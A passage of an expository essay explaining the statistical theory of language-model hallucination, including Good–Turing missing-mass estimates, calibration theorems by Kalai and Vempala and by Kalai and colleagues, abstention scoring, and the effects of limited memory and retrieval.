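The question occurs exactly once with probability *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), because any of the *N* draws could be the one that produces it. It then adds 1/*N* to the fraction of singletons, so

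expected singleton fraction = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1).

The second sum is also the expected missing mass after *N* − 1 draws, which is why removing one example gave the right idea. It exceeds the first sum by Σ *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which is 1/*N* times the expected total probability of the questions that occur exactly once. A total probability is at most 1, so the difference is at most 1/*N*. For the million birthdays, the estimate is therefore too high by at most one in a million on average, regardless of how many people there are or how unevenly their names appear.

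An estimate can be nearly right on average but wrong every time. Suppose a source has only two questions, equally common, and the data contain two examples. The examples are equally likely to match or differ. If they differ, both are singletons and the estimate is 1, although no question is unseen. If they match, there are no singletons and the estimate is 0, although the unseen question has half the probability.

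### How large samples narrow the margin

Such misses become rare with more data. McAllester and Schapire knew of no earlier analysis of how quickly this happens, and they proved a margin of error that depends only on the sample size and the desired confidence level. For a million examples with a singleton rate of 0.2, their two-sided result puts *M* between about 0.065 and 0.335 with 99% confidence. They also proved a tighter upper limit, about 0.211 in this example, but did not know whether a similar lower limit existed.

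McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, supplied better bounds in both directions. Kalai and colleagues use them to show that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*,

|*M* − GT| ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*),

where GT is the Good–Turing estimate and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof adds up three gaps. One is the gap of at most 1/*N* between the two averages. Another is the gap between the singleton fraction and its own average, which is usually small because changing one example changes the fraction by at most 2/*N*. The bounds from McAllester and Ortiz cover the remaining gap, between the missing mass and its average.

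In the birthday example, *N* is 1,000,000 and *γ* is 0.01 for 99% confidence, so the margin is about 0.006 and the missing mass is 0.20 ± 0.006. If abstaining earns half a point, the limit on expected score is between 0.897 and 0.903. A developer can calculate this range without knowing anything about the unseen people.

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. It is about 0.06 for 10,000 examples but almost 2 for ten, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The sample of A to E therefore illustrates the arithmetic but is too small to establish much about the source it was drawn from.

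### Training data that contain "I don't know"

"I don't know" replies do not count as answers, so they do not affect whether a question is a singleton. If question C appears once with its answer and four times with "I don't know", it is still a singleton, although all five examples count towards *N*.

To show that the estimate still works, Kalai and colleagues replace every abstention with the same placeholder, regardless of the question. The abstentions then count as copies of a single item, and the ordinary theorem applies to the altered data. The placeholder adds one singleton if the data contain exactly one abstention, and none otherwise. It may also be missing from the data, but that is unlikely unless abstentions are very rare. Allowing for both possibilities widens the margin to 4.42 √(ln(5/*γ*)/*N*), or about 0.011 for a million examples at 99% confidence.

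When the source of the training data sometimes replies "I don't know", the singleton rate slightly underestimates the missing mass *M*, which is the probability that the next example has a question whose answer is missing from the training data. The rate instead estimates the probability that the next example has such a question and also answers it. If the source replies "I don't know" a tenth of the time, whatever the question, a singleton rate of 0.18 corresponds to a missing mass of 0.20. If it abstains more often on obscure questions than on famous ones, the singleton rate underestimates *M* by more.

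### Misreadings of the singleton rate

The singleton rate in the ten-item sample is 3/10, because three questions occur once and the divisor is the number of examples, not the number of distinct questions. The next question comes from the same source as the ten examples, where A is much more common than C, so the five questions are not equally likely to come next. The phrase "20% of birthday facts" in the example by Kalai and colleagues can be misread in the same way. In the million birthdays, the people who appear once account for a fifth of the examples but at least a third of the people.

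A model can answer C, D and E correctly even though each answer appears only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate in a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates, but the errors that their proof guarantees are all on questions whose answers never appeared in the data. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, they also prove an upper bound, using a model that memorizes every answer in the data and therefore always gets C, D and E right. A real model may forget a birthday that appeared in only one obituary, but the lower bound does not depend on such errors.

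The singletons and the unseen questions have different total probabilities. Good's formula estimates the total probability of all items that occur *r* times as (*r* + 1)*n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of items that occur *r* + 1 times. For *r* = 0, this is the estimate of the missing mass. For *r* = 1, it gives C, D and E a total of 2 × 1/10, or 0.2, although they make up 0.3 of the sample. Their share has to be lowered because the raw shares of A to E add up to 1, which leaves no probability for questions outside the sample.

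The gap between the singletons' share of a sample and their total probability can be far wider. McAllester and Schapire point out that if every item in a large sample occurs only once, the total probability of those items is almost certainly near zero. For example, if a million questions are drawn from a billion equally common ones, about 99.9% of the examples will be singletons, but only about 0.1% of future questions will repeat one of them.

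In a sample as small as ten, Good's formula fails for the more frequent questions. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to questions that occur four times, although there are none, and zero to B. Good recommended smoothing the counts before using the formula, so that the number of questions changes gradually from one frequency to the next.

### When almost nothing is missing

A margin of 0.006 is small compared with a missing mass of 0.2, but it is 6,000 times a missing mass of one in a million. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its own value for every source.

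In one of their examples, all but one in a trillion questions from one source are about Einstein, and all but one in a hundred trillion from another. A sample of a million questions from either source will almost certainly be entirely about Einstein. Any method must then give the same estimate of the missing mass for both sources, but one missing mass is 100 times the other, so the estimate is wrong by a factor of at least ten for at least one of them.

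More data from either source would eventually tell them apart, but Mossel and Ohannessian's main theorem shows that for any estimation method, there is a single source on which the method keeps failing at larger and larger sample sizes. To construct it, they start with a distribution in which the first item has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and then split the rarer items into unequal pairs. Two sources of this kind can produce identical samples while their missing masses differ in a ratio of 7 to 5. The theorem guarantees only a slight failure, a relative error of more than 1 in 10,000 with a probability of more than 1 in 10,000, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest values for which it holds.

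The missing mass is easier to estimate when a source has many rare items. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, show that the Good–Turing estimate can fail when probabilities fall geometrically but more steeply than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. At some sample sizes, including arbitrarily large ones, there is a substantial chance that the sample contains no singletons, which makes the estimate zero. They also prove that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the number of items with a probability of at least *x* grows roughly in proportion to 1/*x*^*α* as *x* shrinks, for some *α* between 0 and 1. Such a source keeps producing many singletons as the sample grows. Mossel and Ohannessian note that language is often heavy-tailed.

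If *α* is one half, a hundred times more data will contain about ten times as many singletons, so the singleton rate drops to about a tenth of its former value. The share of distinct questions that occur exactly once, however, settles at *α*. A developer who divided singletons by the number of distinct questions would therefore wrongly conclude that more data had not reduced the missing mass.

The impossibility result matters little for the limit on expected score. That limit is almost exactly 1 whether the missing mass is one in a million or one in a hundred million. The difference would matter to a company whose model answers a billion questions a day, since about 1,000 of them would be unseen in the first case and 10 in the second.

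### Counting facts in real text

The million birthday pairs are easy to count because each is a separate question with a standard wording and a correct answer. Pretraining text is not organized this way, so measuring its singleton rate requires deciding which passages state facts and which of those state the same fact. A program that treats "born on 3 July" and "her birthday is 3 July" as different facts will count two singletons where there are none, and its estimate will be too high.

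Copying lowers the estimate. If a second newspaper reprinted every obituary, no birthday would appear only once and the estimate would drop to zero, even though the same people would still be missing from the data. Reprints violate the theorem's assumption that draws are independent.

A researcher can estimate the singleton rate without a complete list of facts and counts, because the rate is the probability that a randomly chosen example has no match elsewhere in the data. They could take 1,000 random statements of birthdays from the training text and search the rest of it for another mention of each. If 200 had no match, the estimated singleton rate would be 0.20, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.025. This method would still require access to the training text and a search that recognizes the same fact in different words. The 20% in the example by Kalai and colleagues is hypothetical,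 not an estimate from such a sample.

### The missing mass of a model's own answers

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use "missing mass" for a different quantity. They ask a model the same question several times, and their missing mass is the probability that the right answer is not among the replies. *M* instead concerns questions whose answers are missing from the training data.

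Noorani and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a family of techniques that return a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If a model produces the right answer in its first few attempts only 60% or 70% of the time, the set must sometimes include a catch-all label, "everything else", to keep the guarantee, and that label doesn't help the user. Their method uses the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much probability lies outside the replies so far, and a related estimate to decide whether another attempt is worth making. In tests with two language models on three tasks, it gave more informative sets than existing conformal methods.

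DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so all three are singletons and the Good–Turing estimate is 1. Three replies are very few, but the estimate correctly suggests that the model had no consistent answer. If the model had answered 3 July all three times, the estimate would have been 0 and the date would still have been wrong. Repeated sampling can reveal which other answers a model might give, but it can't distinguish a model that always gives the same false date from one that always gives the right date. Noorani and colleagues derive their principles for an ideal model whose replies follow the true distribution of answers, then adapt the method so that its guarantee also holds for other models.

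## Why a calibrated base model guesses instead of abstaining

For the million birthdays, the best policy is to memorize every answer in the data and abstain on the one-fifth of future questions about people outside it. Pretraining does not produce this policy because it trains a model to predict text, and text about an unfamiliar person's birthday usually gives a date.

Developers measure predictions by *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the text that appeared. Suppose a new obituary gives the birthday of a woman who is not in the training data. A model that gave each date a probability of 1/365 has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. A model that gave "I don't know" 99% and divided the other 1% evenly among the dates has a loss of 10.5, and one that gave "I don't know" 100% has an infinite loss. The ranking reverses when the models are scored on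 their answers to a question. With an abstention reward of one half, the first model expects less than 0.003 points and the second about 0.495.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala calculated how often a language model that predicts text well must hallucinate. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that predicts such sentences saves typing, but a sentence like this is almost certainly false if a model makes it up.

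In this setting, the model writes documents without a prompt. Each document contains at most one such statement, and every statement in the training data is true. Facts are the statements that the data source can produce, and all other plausible statements are hallucinations. Facts must be *sparse*, meaning that false statements far outnumber true ones. They must also be *regular*, meaning that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

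Kalai and Vempala define calibration by grouping the statements that a model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if statements from each group appear as often in the source's documents as in the model's output. For example, if a model gives 1,000 different lunches a probability of 0.0001 each, a tenth of the source's documents should mention one of those lunches. Some of the 1,000 may be common and others may never have happened. The definition applies to facts instead of words because one fact has many wordings. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but produce mostly gibberish.

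With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on *N* documents then satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√*N*,

where miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a million documents report lunches, half of them report a lunch that appears only once, and there are a million false lunches for every true one. The last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 49% of its documents.

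The proof first shows that a calibrated model produces unseen statements with probability close to the missing mass *M*, the probability that the source produces one. The model gives every statement in a group equal probability, so some of the unseen statements' probability can shift to seen ones, but only a little, because unseen statements vastly outnumber them. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the data do not indicate which few are true, so almost everything the model produces from outside its data is a hallucination.

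In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that produces a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate and otherwise repeats a random fact from its data. Its hallucination rate is at most the singleton rate, and for a million documents its miscalibration is below 0.008 with 99% confidence. They admit that it is not a good language model, since it would produce Einstein's birthday no more often than a stranger's.

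Lunches do not fit the assumptions perfectly. Once the data include what Wilkins ate on Tuesday, every statement that he ate something else at that meal is false, so the unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the theorem allows some statements to be up to *r* times as likely as the average, but multiplies the 300 by *r*.

The theorem gives no useful bound for birthdays. Each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is at least 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it from a singleton rate of 0.2 makes the bound negative. The theorem's setting also has no questions and no option to answer "I don't know".

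### From judging answers to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to questions and abstentions by comparing the task of generating a response with the task of judging whether a given response is valid. A model can avoid all errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting random examples from error-free training data. Both kinds of model predict new text very poorly, so a proof that base models make errors has to take into account how well base models predict text.

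In the judging task, called *is-it-valid*, half the items are questions with valid responses from the source of the training data, and half are questions with a wrong answer picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task by marking a response as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. For birthdays, this threshold is 1/364.

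Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid responses to a question. A birthday question has two, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If these counts vary between questions, the theorem uses the largest |*V*| and the smallest |*E*|. The model gives some responses a probability above the threshold, and δ is the difference between how often the model produces one of these responses and how often the source does.

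The next table applies the theorem to one stranger's birthday, assuming that the source always gives the date.

| Model's response | Misclassification rate | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each date with probability 1/365 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Always the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

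The model in the first row gives every date a probability just below 1/364, so the examiner marks them all as errors, including the right one. The examiner also marks the right date as an error for the abstaining model, but that model's δ is 1, so the bound places no limit on its error rate.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the model's misclassification rate in the judging test, because errors make up half the test items and are all equally likely to appear. The model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. The total probability that the model generates an error above the threshold is therefore at least twice what those errors add to the misclassification rate.

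Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid responses to which the model assigns too low a probability. The probability that the source produces a response below the threshold is twice the rate of these misclassifications, and the model's probability of doing so is the same to within δ. Few of the model's responses below the threshold can be valid, since a question has at most |*V*| valid responses and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| here. The rest must be errors, and adding the results for responses above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

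### Why pretraining makes δ small

The predictions of a model with a large δ are easy to improve. Suppose the model produces responses above the threshold half the time, while the source produces them 70% of the time. Raising the probabilities of those responses by 40% and lowering the others by 40% would close the gap and reduce the cross-entropy by about 0.08.

In the general case, Kalai and colleagues multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They show that the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in *s* lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

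This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also uses the loss on new text from the source, whereas developers train on a finite sample. A model that outputs only its training examples can have a low loss on that sample, but its loss on new text is infinite.

A small δ is a weak requirement. Even a model that knows nothing about language and gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing the share of training responses above the threshold with the share of the model's own responses above it. Full calibration would require the probabilities to be right at every level. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

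### The theorem on arbitrary facts

To apply the reduction to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need to know how badly a model judges birthdays for people absent from its training data. As in the argument for the limit on expected score, they draw each of these birthdays only after training is over.

Suppose the trained model gives *k* of the 365 dates a probability above the threshold. The right date, drawn now, is outside those *k* with probability 1 − *k*/365, and the examiner then wrongly marks it as an error. A random wrong date is also equally likely to be any of the 365, since the right date it has to avoid is itself random. It is among the *k* with probability *k*/365, and the examiner then wrongly marks it as valid. Each case makes up half the test, so the chance of a mistake is

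½ × (1 − *k*/365) + ½ × *k*/365 = ½,

whatever *k* is. No amount of training makes the model better than a coin at this.

If the source always answers, unseen questions make up a share *M* of the test, so doubling the misclassification rate gives at least about *M*. Lucky draws could push it lower, but a question that the source asks often is unlikely to be missing from the data. The unseen questions are therefore individually rare, and luck on one has little effect on the total. Replacing *M* with its Good–Turing estimate, the singleton rate, gives the theorem. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on *N* examples satisfies

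error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Kalai and colleagues prove their upper bound with a model that memorizes every answer in the data. On an unseen question, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is calibrated at every threshold, since all the dates for a stranger have the same probability and are either all above a threshold or all below it. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is no more than

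singleton rate × (1 − 1/*m*) + 13/√*N*,

where *m* is the largest number of possible answers to any question.

The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 0.2 and 365 possible dates.

| Training examples *N* | Finite-sample term in the lower bound | Guaranteed error rate if δ = 0 | Highest error rate of the constructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None | 0.329 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
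| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |

For the million birthdays, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at least 0.077 − δ. Kalai and colleagues summarize their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The bound is close to 20% when the collection is very large and δ is zero. With 10,000 examples, the bound is positive only if more than 90% of the examples occur exactly once.

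Most of the 0.118 arises because the proof replaces two square roots with larger but simpler expressions. Keeping the square roots reduces the term to about 0.027 for a million examples, which raises the guarantee to about 0.167 − δ. Even then, 10,000 examples are too few to give a useful guarantee at a singleton rate of 0.2.

The no-free-lunch bound alone puts the expected error rate of a model that always answers at about 0.20 or more, so the reduction is not needed for such a model. The theorem is useful because it also covers models that may abstain, and δ reflects their abstentions.

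### What abstaining does to δ

A model could recall every birthday in the data and abstain on all the others, while the source, as in the million birthdays example, always gives a date. The model gives each of its responses a probability of 1, so all of them are above the threshold. The source never says "I don't know", so it gives those same responses only on the seen questions, with total probability 1 − *M*. The difference, δ, is therefore *M*. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate cancels the bound, which is correct because this model makes no errors.

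If the model instead abstains half the time on each unseen question and picks a random date the other half, δ falls to *M*/2, or 0.1, and the error rate rises to just under 0.1. Each percentage point of abstention beyond what the source produces lowers the error rate by about one point and raises δ by one point.

A model can abstain on every unseen question and keep δ at zero only by making errors on seen questions. Suppose it recalls each seen birthday with probability 0.75 and spreads the remaining 0.25 evenly over the wrong dates. Its responses above the threshold have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.8, which matches the source, so δ is zero. But the model is wrong on a quarter of the seen questions, or 20% of all questions, which is the same error rate as a model that guesses on the unseen questions.

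Pretraining would not produce this model anyway. The rescaling argument applies to any set of responses, including the set of all abstentions. If a model abstains more often than the source, multiplying the probability of all its abstentions by a factor below 1 reduces its loss. At minimum loss, the model abstains exactly as often as the source.

Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text would not by itself fix this. Suppose a tenth of the source's replies are abstentions, whatever the question. A calibrated model will then abstain on a tenth of the questions about strangers and invent a date for the rest, so with *M* at 0.2 its error rate is still about 0.18. Abstentions in ordinary text reflect gaps in the writer's knowledge rather than gaps in the model's training data. Someone who writes "I don't know Zdan's birthday" doesn't know the date, but the author of an obituary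 does, and a model that predicts obituaries well will write a date too.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Poor calibration here means a high δ, which compares the model's responses with the source's text. It does not measure whether the model can tell how likely its answer is to be right. A base model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has the information it needs to abstain under any sensible scoring rule. Post-training has to make it respond with "I don't know" when its best answer has such a low probability. This increases δ, but the model does not have to lose the information.

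### Errors with other causes

The singleton rate cannot account for every hallucination. Models are known to invent references to books and articles, yet few real references should appear only once in the training text, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. Kalai and Vempala, as well as the later papers, therefore look for the cause in the models. A neural network has to store an enormous number of facts of all kinds, and it is less reliable than a simple database of titles built from the same text.

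The reduction covers such errors too, because a model that represents a subject badly will also classify responses badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", at least half its completions are wrong. The training text contains the information needed to do better, and a model with a longer context can use it.

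### Giving up calibration is not enough

A model that gives 3 July as every stranger's birthday is badly calibrated and almost always wrong. Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava examine this kind of case in *Innovation*, using Kalai and Vempala's setting. In their terms, a model *innovates* if it has any chance of producing a statement absent from its training data, and its innovation rate is the probability that it produces such a statement.

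Since all the training data are true, every hallucination is a new statement, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. The converse is almost true. Let *K* again be the largest possible number of facts and *U* the number of possible statements absent from the data, each equally likely to be true. A model that innovates then has a hallucination rate above zero with probability at least 1 − *K*/*U*. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the chance that such a model never hallucinates is at most one in a million.

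With a probability of at least 99%, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − 100*K*/*U*. In the same example, a model that produces new statements 20% of the time hallucinates at least 19.998% of the time. Concentrating its probability on one new statement instead of spreading it over many doesn't help, because nearly all new statements are false and that one is almost certainly false too.

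Neither result involves calibration or the size of the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved a version of their theorem that, like these results, does not assume equal expected frequencies, but its error term grows with the number of documents. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that version guarantees nothing once there are more than about a million documents, so it remained possible that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

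Their results are much weaker when stated in terms of the missing mass. A calibrated model innovates whenever any fact is missing from its data, but they guarantee an innovation rate of only *M*/(*K* + 1). With a million facts and *M* at 0.2, that is one in five million. Kalai and Vempala's stronger assumptions give a far more useful guarantee. The innovation rate does have a practical advantage, because a developer with access to the training data can measure it by checking which of a model's statements occur there.

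A model can still avoid hallucination by abstaining. Kalai and Vempala count a document that contains no fact, such as "I don't know", as neither new nor false.

This argument depends on the facts being arbitrary. A comparison of two numbers can be both new and true, and Kalai and Vempala point out that people know they can make up a true inequality but not a real book title. They think language models could conceivably represent the same difference, in which case post-training could suppress made-up titles without suppressing new inequalities.

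### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is about calibrated models, and it warns readers not to take its result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, though its title could give that impression. Many people have concluded that hallucination can never be eliminated. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mentions articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American* that make this claim, as well as a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli called *Hallucination is Inevitable*.

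Xu and co-authors draw on the theory of computation, which establishes that some problems are impossible for any computer to solve or would take impossibly long. Kalai and colleagues accept that computational hardness causes errors. For example, a model that must decrypt a message without the key will nearly always get it wrong. But they count "I don't know" as a valid response, and giving it takes no computing power. Their counterexample to the claim that errors are inevitable, a question-and-answer database with a calculator, also avoids errors by answering "I don't know."

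A proof that every model must hallucinate has to either require an answer to every question or count abstentions as hallucinations. It is unreasonable to require an answer about a stranger's birthday, and "I don't know" is not a hallucination in the usual sense because it is not a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues are right on the narrow point that a system can avoid false answers.

Avoiding errors can limit the range of valid outputs a model produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even when it cannot identify the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied what happens to the variety of the output. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must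 either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Abstention is consistent with this trade-off, because a model that abstains gives up some of its range. It loses almost nothing of value by declining to guess strangers' birthdays. But a model that was this cautious about everything, and only repeated statements from its training text, could not compare two new numbers or write an original sentence.

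A useful chatbot will also answer some questions without being certain. If it answers whenever it is more than 90% sure, and its probabilities are accurate, up to a tenth of its answers may be false. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but would also make the chatbot withhold many answers that are probably right.

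## Where the assumptions behind the limit fail

The limit on expected score assumes that a perfect learner gets a question right if the training data contain the answer, and that otherwise its best guess is right with probability 1/*m*. Many real questions fit neither case. For example, an obituary might leave out a woman's date of birth but mention that she died on her eightieth birthday, or a newspaper might print the wrong date of birth.

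### A limit for any kind of fact

A more general limit covers these cases. Given the training data, each possible answer to a question has some probability of being right. Call the highest of these probabilities *q*. A policy that answers the question expects at most *q*, and one that abstains gets *t*, so no policy can expect more than the larger of the two. Taking the average over all questions gives

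expected score ≤ average of max(*t*, *q*).

A policy reaches this limit by following Chow's rule on every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a test-taker's beliefs in a similar way, but use this description only to prove that right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining.

For arbitrary facts in error-free data, *q* is 1 on seen questions and 1/*m* on unseen ones, so the general limit reduces to the earlier one, (1 − *M*) + *M* × max(*t*, 1/*m*).

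Suppose the data contain the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. For another 15, they contain clues that make one answer 80% likely. The last 15 are about strangers' birthdays. With an abstention reward of 0.5, the limit is 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.895. Treating all 30 unanswered questions as arbitrary would give 0.85. If the reward is 0.9, abstaining scores better than giving an answer that is 80% likely to be right, so both calculations give 0.97.

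### Facts that follow from other facts

The missing-mass limit is too low when a model can infer answers that do not appear in the data. In the million-birthday example, a fifth of future questions are about people outside the data. If a quarter of those people have a twin in the data, and the data identify the twins, a model can work out their birthdays. With a reward of *t* = 0.5 for abstaining, the limit then rises from 0.90 to 0.925. Knowing the star sign of someone outside the data makes no difference at this reward, because about 30 dates remain possible. It would help only if the reward for abstaining were below about 0.03.

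Kalai and Vempala exclude the lunches of people who eat the same thing in the same place every day from their set of arbitrary facts. They suggest that a model might hallucinate less about lunches if there were many such people, because it could learn their habits. They also admit that facts can overlap. For example, a report that Wilkins ate at Salumeria last Tuesday also implies that Wilkins has eaten there at least once.

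In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculate how much it helps when one fact answers several questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions with ten possible answers each, and a learner sees 200 facts. If each fact answers one question, the learner has to guess on the other 800 and gets at least 72% of all questions wrong. If each fact answers four questions, only 200 remain and the minimum error rate drops to 18%. A birthday, for example, also determines the day's number in the year and how many days are left until New Year. The calculation assumes the learner knows how to get from one answer to the next.

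Some answers follow from the available information but cannot be worked out reliably. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many inputs a system that never hallucinates can be guaranteed to answer correctly. If a computer program prints either 0 or 1 and then stops, its text determines which it prints. But other programs run for ever, and no general method can recognize them all. A system that always replies, with either an answer or an abstention, and never gives a false answer must therefore abstain on some of the programs that do stop. *q* is 1 for every program that stops, but no computer that always replies can reach the limit on all of them.

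### When a model can look the answer up

If a model can search the web or a database, the missing mass should include only questions whose answers are in neither the training data nor anything the model can retrieve. Suppose a search finds the right date for three quarters of the questions about people missing from the million birthdays. The missing mass then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the limit at *t* = 0.5 rises from 0.90 to 0.975.

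Abstaining is still the best response to the questions that remain. Kalai and colleagues expect there will always be some, such as those about unlisted birthdays. A search for an obscure person may also return someone else with the same name, so the model has a date but *q* is below 1.

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right document. When models translate or summarize a text, they sometimes add facts that are not in it, even when told not to. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, since checking the output against the text would catch them. Kalai and colleagues point out that search may also fail to prevent errors such as miscounted letters.

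### Wrong data and unclear questions

The missing-mass limit is too high if some of the recorded answers are wrong. Suppose 2% of the birthdays in the data are misprints and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. Each recorded date is then correct with probability *q* = 0.98, and the limit at *t* = 0.5 drops from 0.90 to 0.884 (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.1). If abstaining earned 0.99, the model should abstain even on people it has read about.

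Two independent sources that agree are much stronger evidence than one. If misprints are spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, two sources will print the same wrong date for only about one person in 900,000. But many errors spread by copying, so agreement between sources may be weak evidence. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat such errors and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

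Kalai and Vempala's theory does not count repeating a false statement from the source as a hallucination. *Innovation* explains that the theory has no separate notion of truth, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact. The theory also assumes that the world does not change. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model trained last year may confidently name a mayor who has since left office.

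A user's question may be ambiguous even when the data are correct. If the data contain birthdays for five people called John Smith, and a user is equally likely to mean any of them, the best answer to "When was John Smith born?" has a *q* of about one fifth. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of an error does not cover such cases, because it depends only on the question and the response.

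### Facts that a model has read but not kept

A real model may forget facts that it has seen. Wang and colleagues argue that explanations based on missing facts overlook this second source of error. They give a learner a fixed number of bits in which to store the answers it has seen and prove, for equally common questions, that

error rate ≥ (1 − *M*) × *D* + *M* × (1 − 1/*m*).

The second term is the error from guessing on unseen questions. *D* is the lowest error rate the learner can achieve on the seen ones with the bits it has. It comes from Claude Shannon's *rate-distortion theory*, which gives the fewest bits needed to store data to a given accuracy. For answers with *m* equally likely values,

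bits per fact = log₂ *m* + *D* log₂ *D* + (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*) − *D* log₂(*m* − 1).

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the learner has to store 96 facts in the same space, *D* is about 0.26, meaning it will be wrong on about a quarter of the facts it has seen.

The learner could instead memorize 48 of the facts perfectly and ignore the rest. This is a bad choice if it has to answer every question, because it guesses wrong on 90% of the facts it ignored, which makes its error rate 45% across all 96. But if abstaining earns half a point, 48 correct answers and 48 abstentions average 0.75, slightly more than the 0.74 it would get by answering everything from a blurred memory. So the reward for abstaining can affect which facts are worth storing, as well as which questions to answer.

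Limited memory means that extra data eventually stop helping. Wang and colleagues note that it does not by itself make more data harmful, because a learner can ignore facts in this way.

Memory may not be a real constraint for birthdays. One date takes 8.5 bits, so the dates of 600,000 people would fit in about 640 kilobytes. Wang and colleagues' main formula leaves out the memory needed to store which questions the answers belong to. By their formula for that memory, picking out 600,000 people from 8 billion takes another 15 bits per person. The total is still under 2 megabytes, while large models have billions of parameters.

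Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, reply that the memory available for such facts can be far smaller than the model's size suggests. Training methods discourage pure memorization, and language and reasoning take precedence because they improve predictions more. According to research reviewed in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), limited capacity can also favour frequent facts over rare ones. If so, the birthdays a model loses will mostly be those that appeared only once in its training data, for example in a single obituary.

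### Telling known questions from unknown ones

A model may also abstain on a question it could have answered, or answer one it should have left alone. Suppose it abstains on a share *a* of the questions it has seen and answers the others correctly. Its average score on seen questions is (1 − *a*) + *at*. Suppose it answers a share *b* of the unseen questions, where a guess is right with probability 1/*m*, and abstains on the rest. Its average there is (1 − *b*)*t* + *b*/*m*. Weighting the two averages by the probability of each kind of question gives

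expected score = (1 − *M*)[(1 − *a*) + *at*] + *M*[(1 − *b*)*t* + *b*/*m*].

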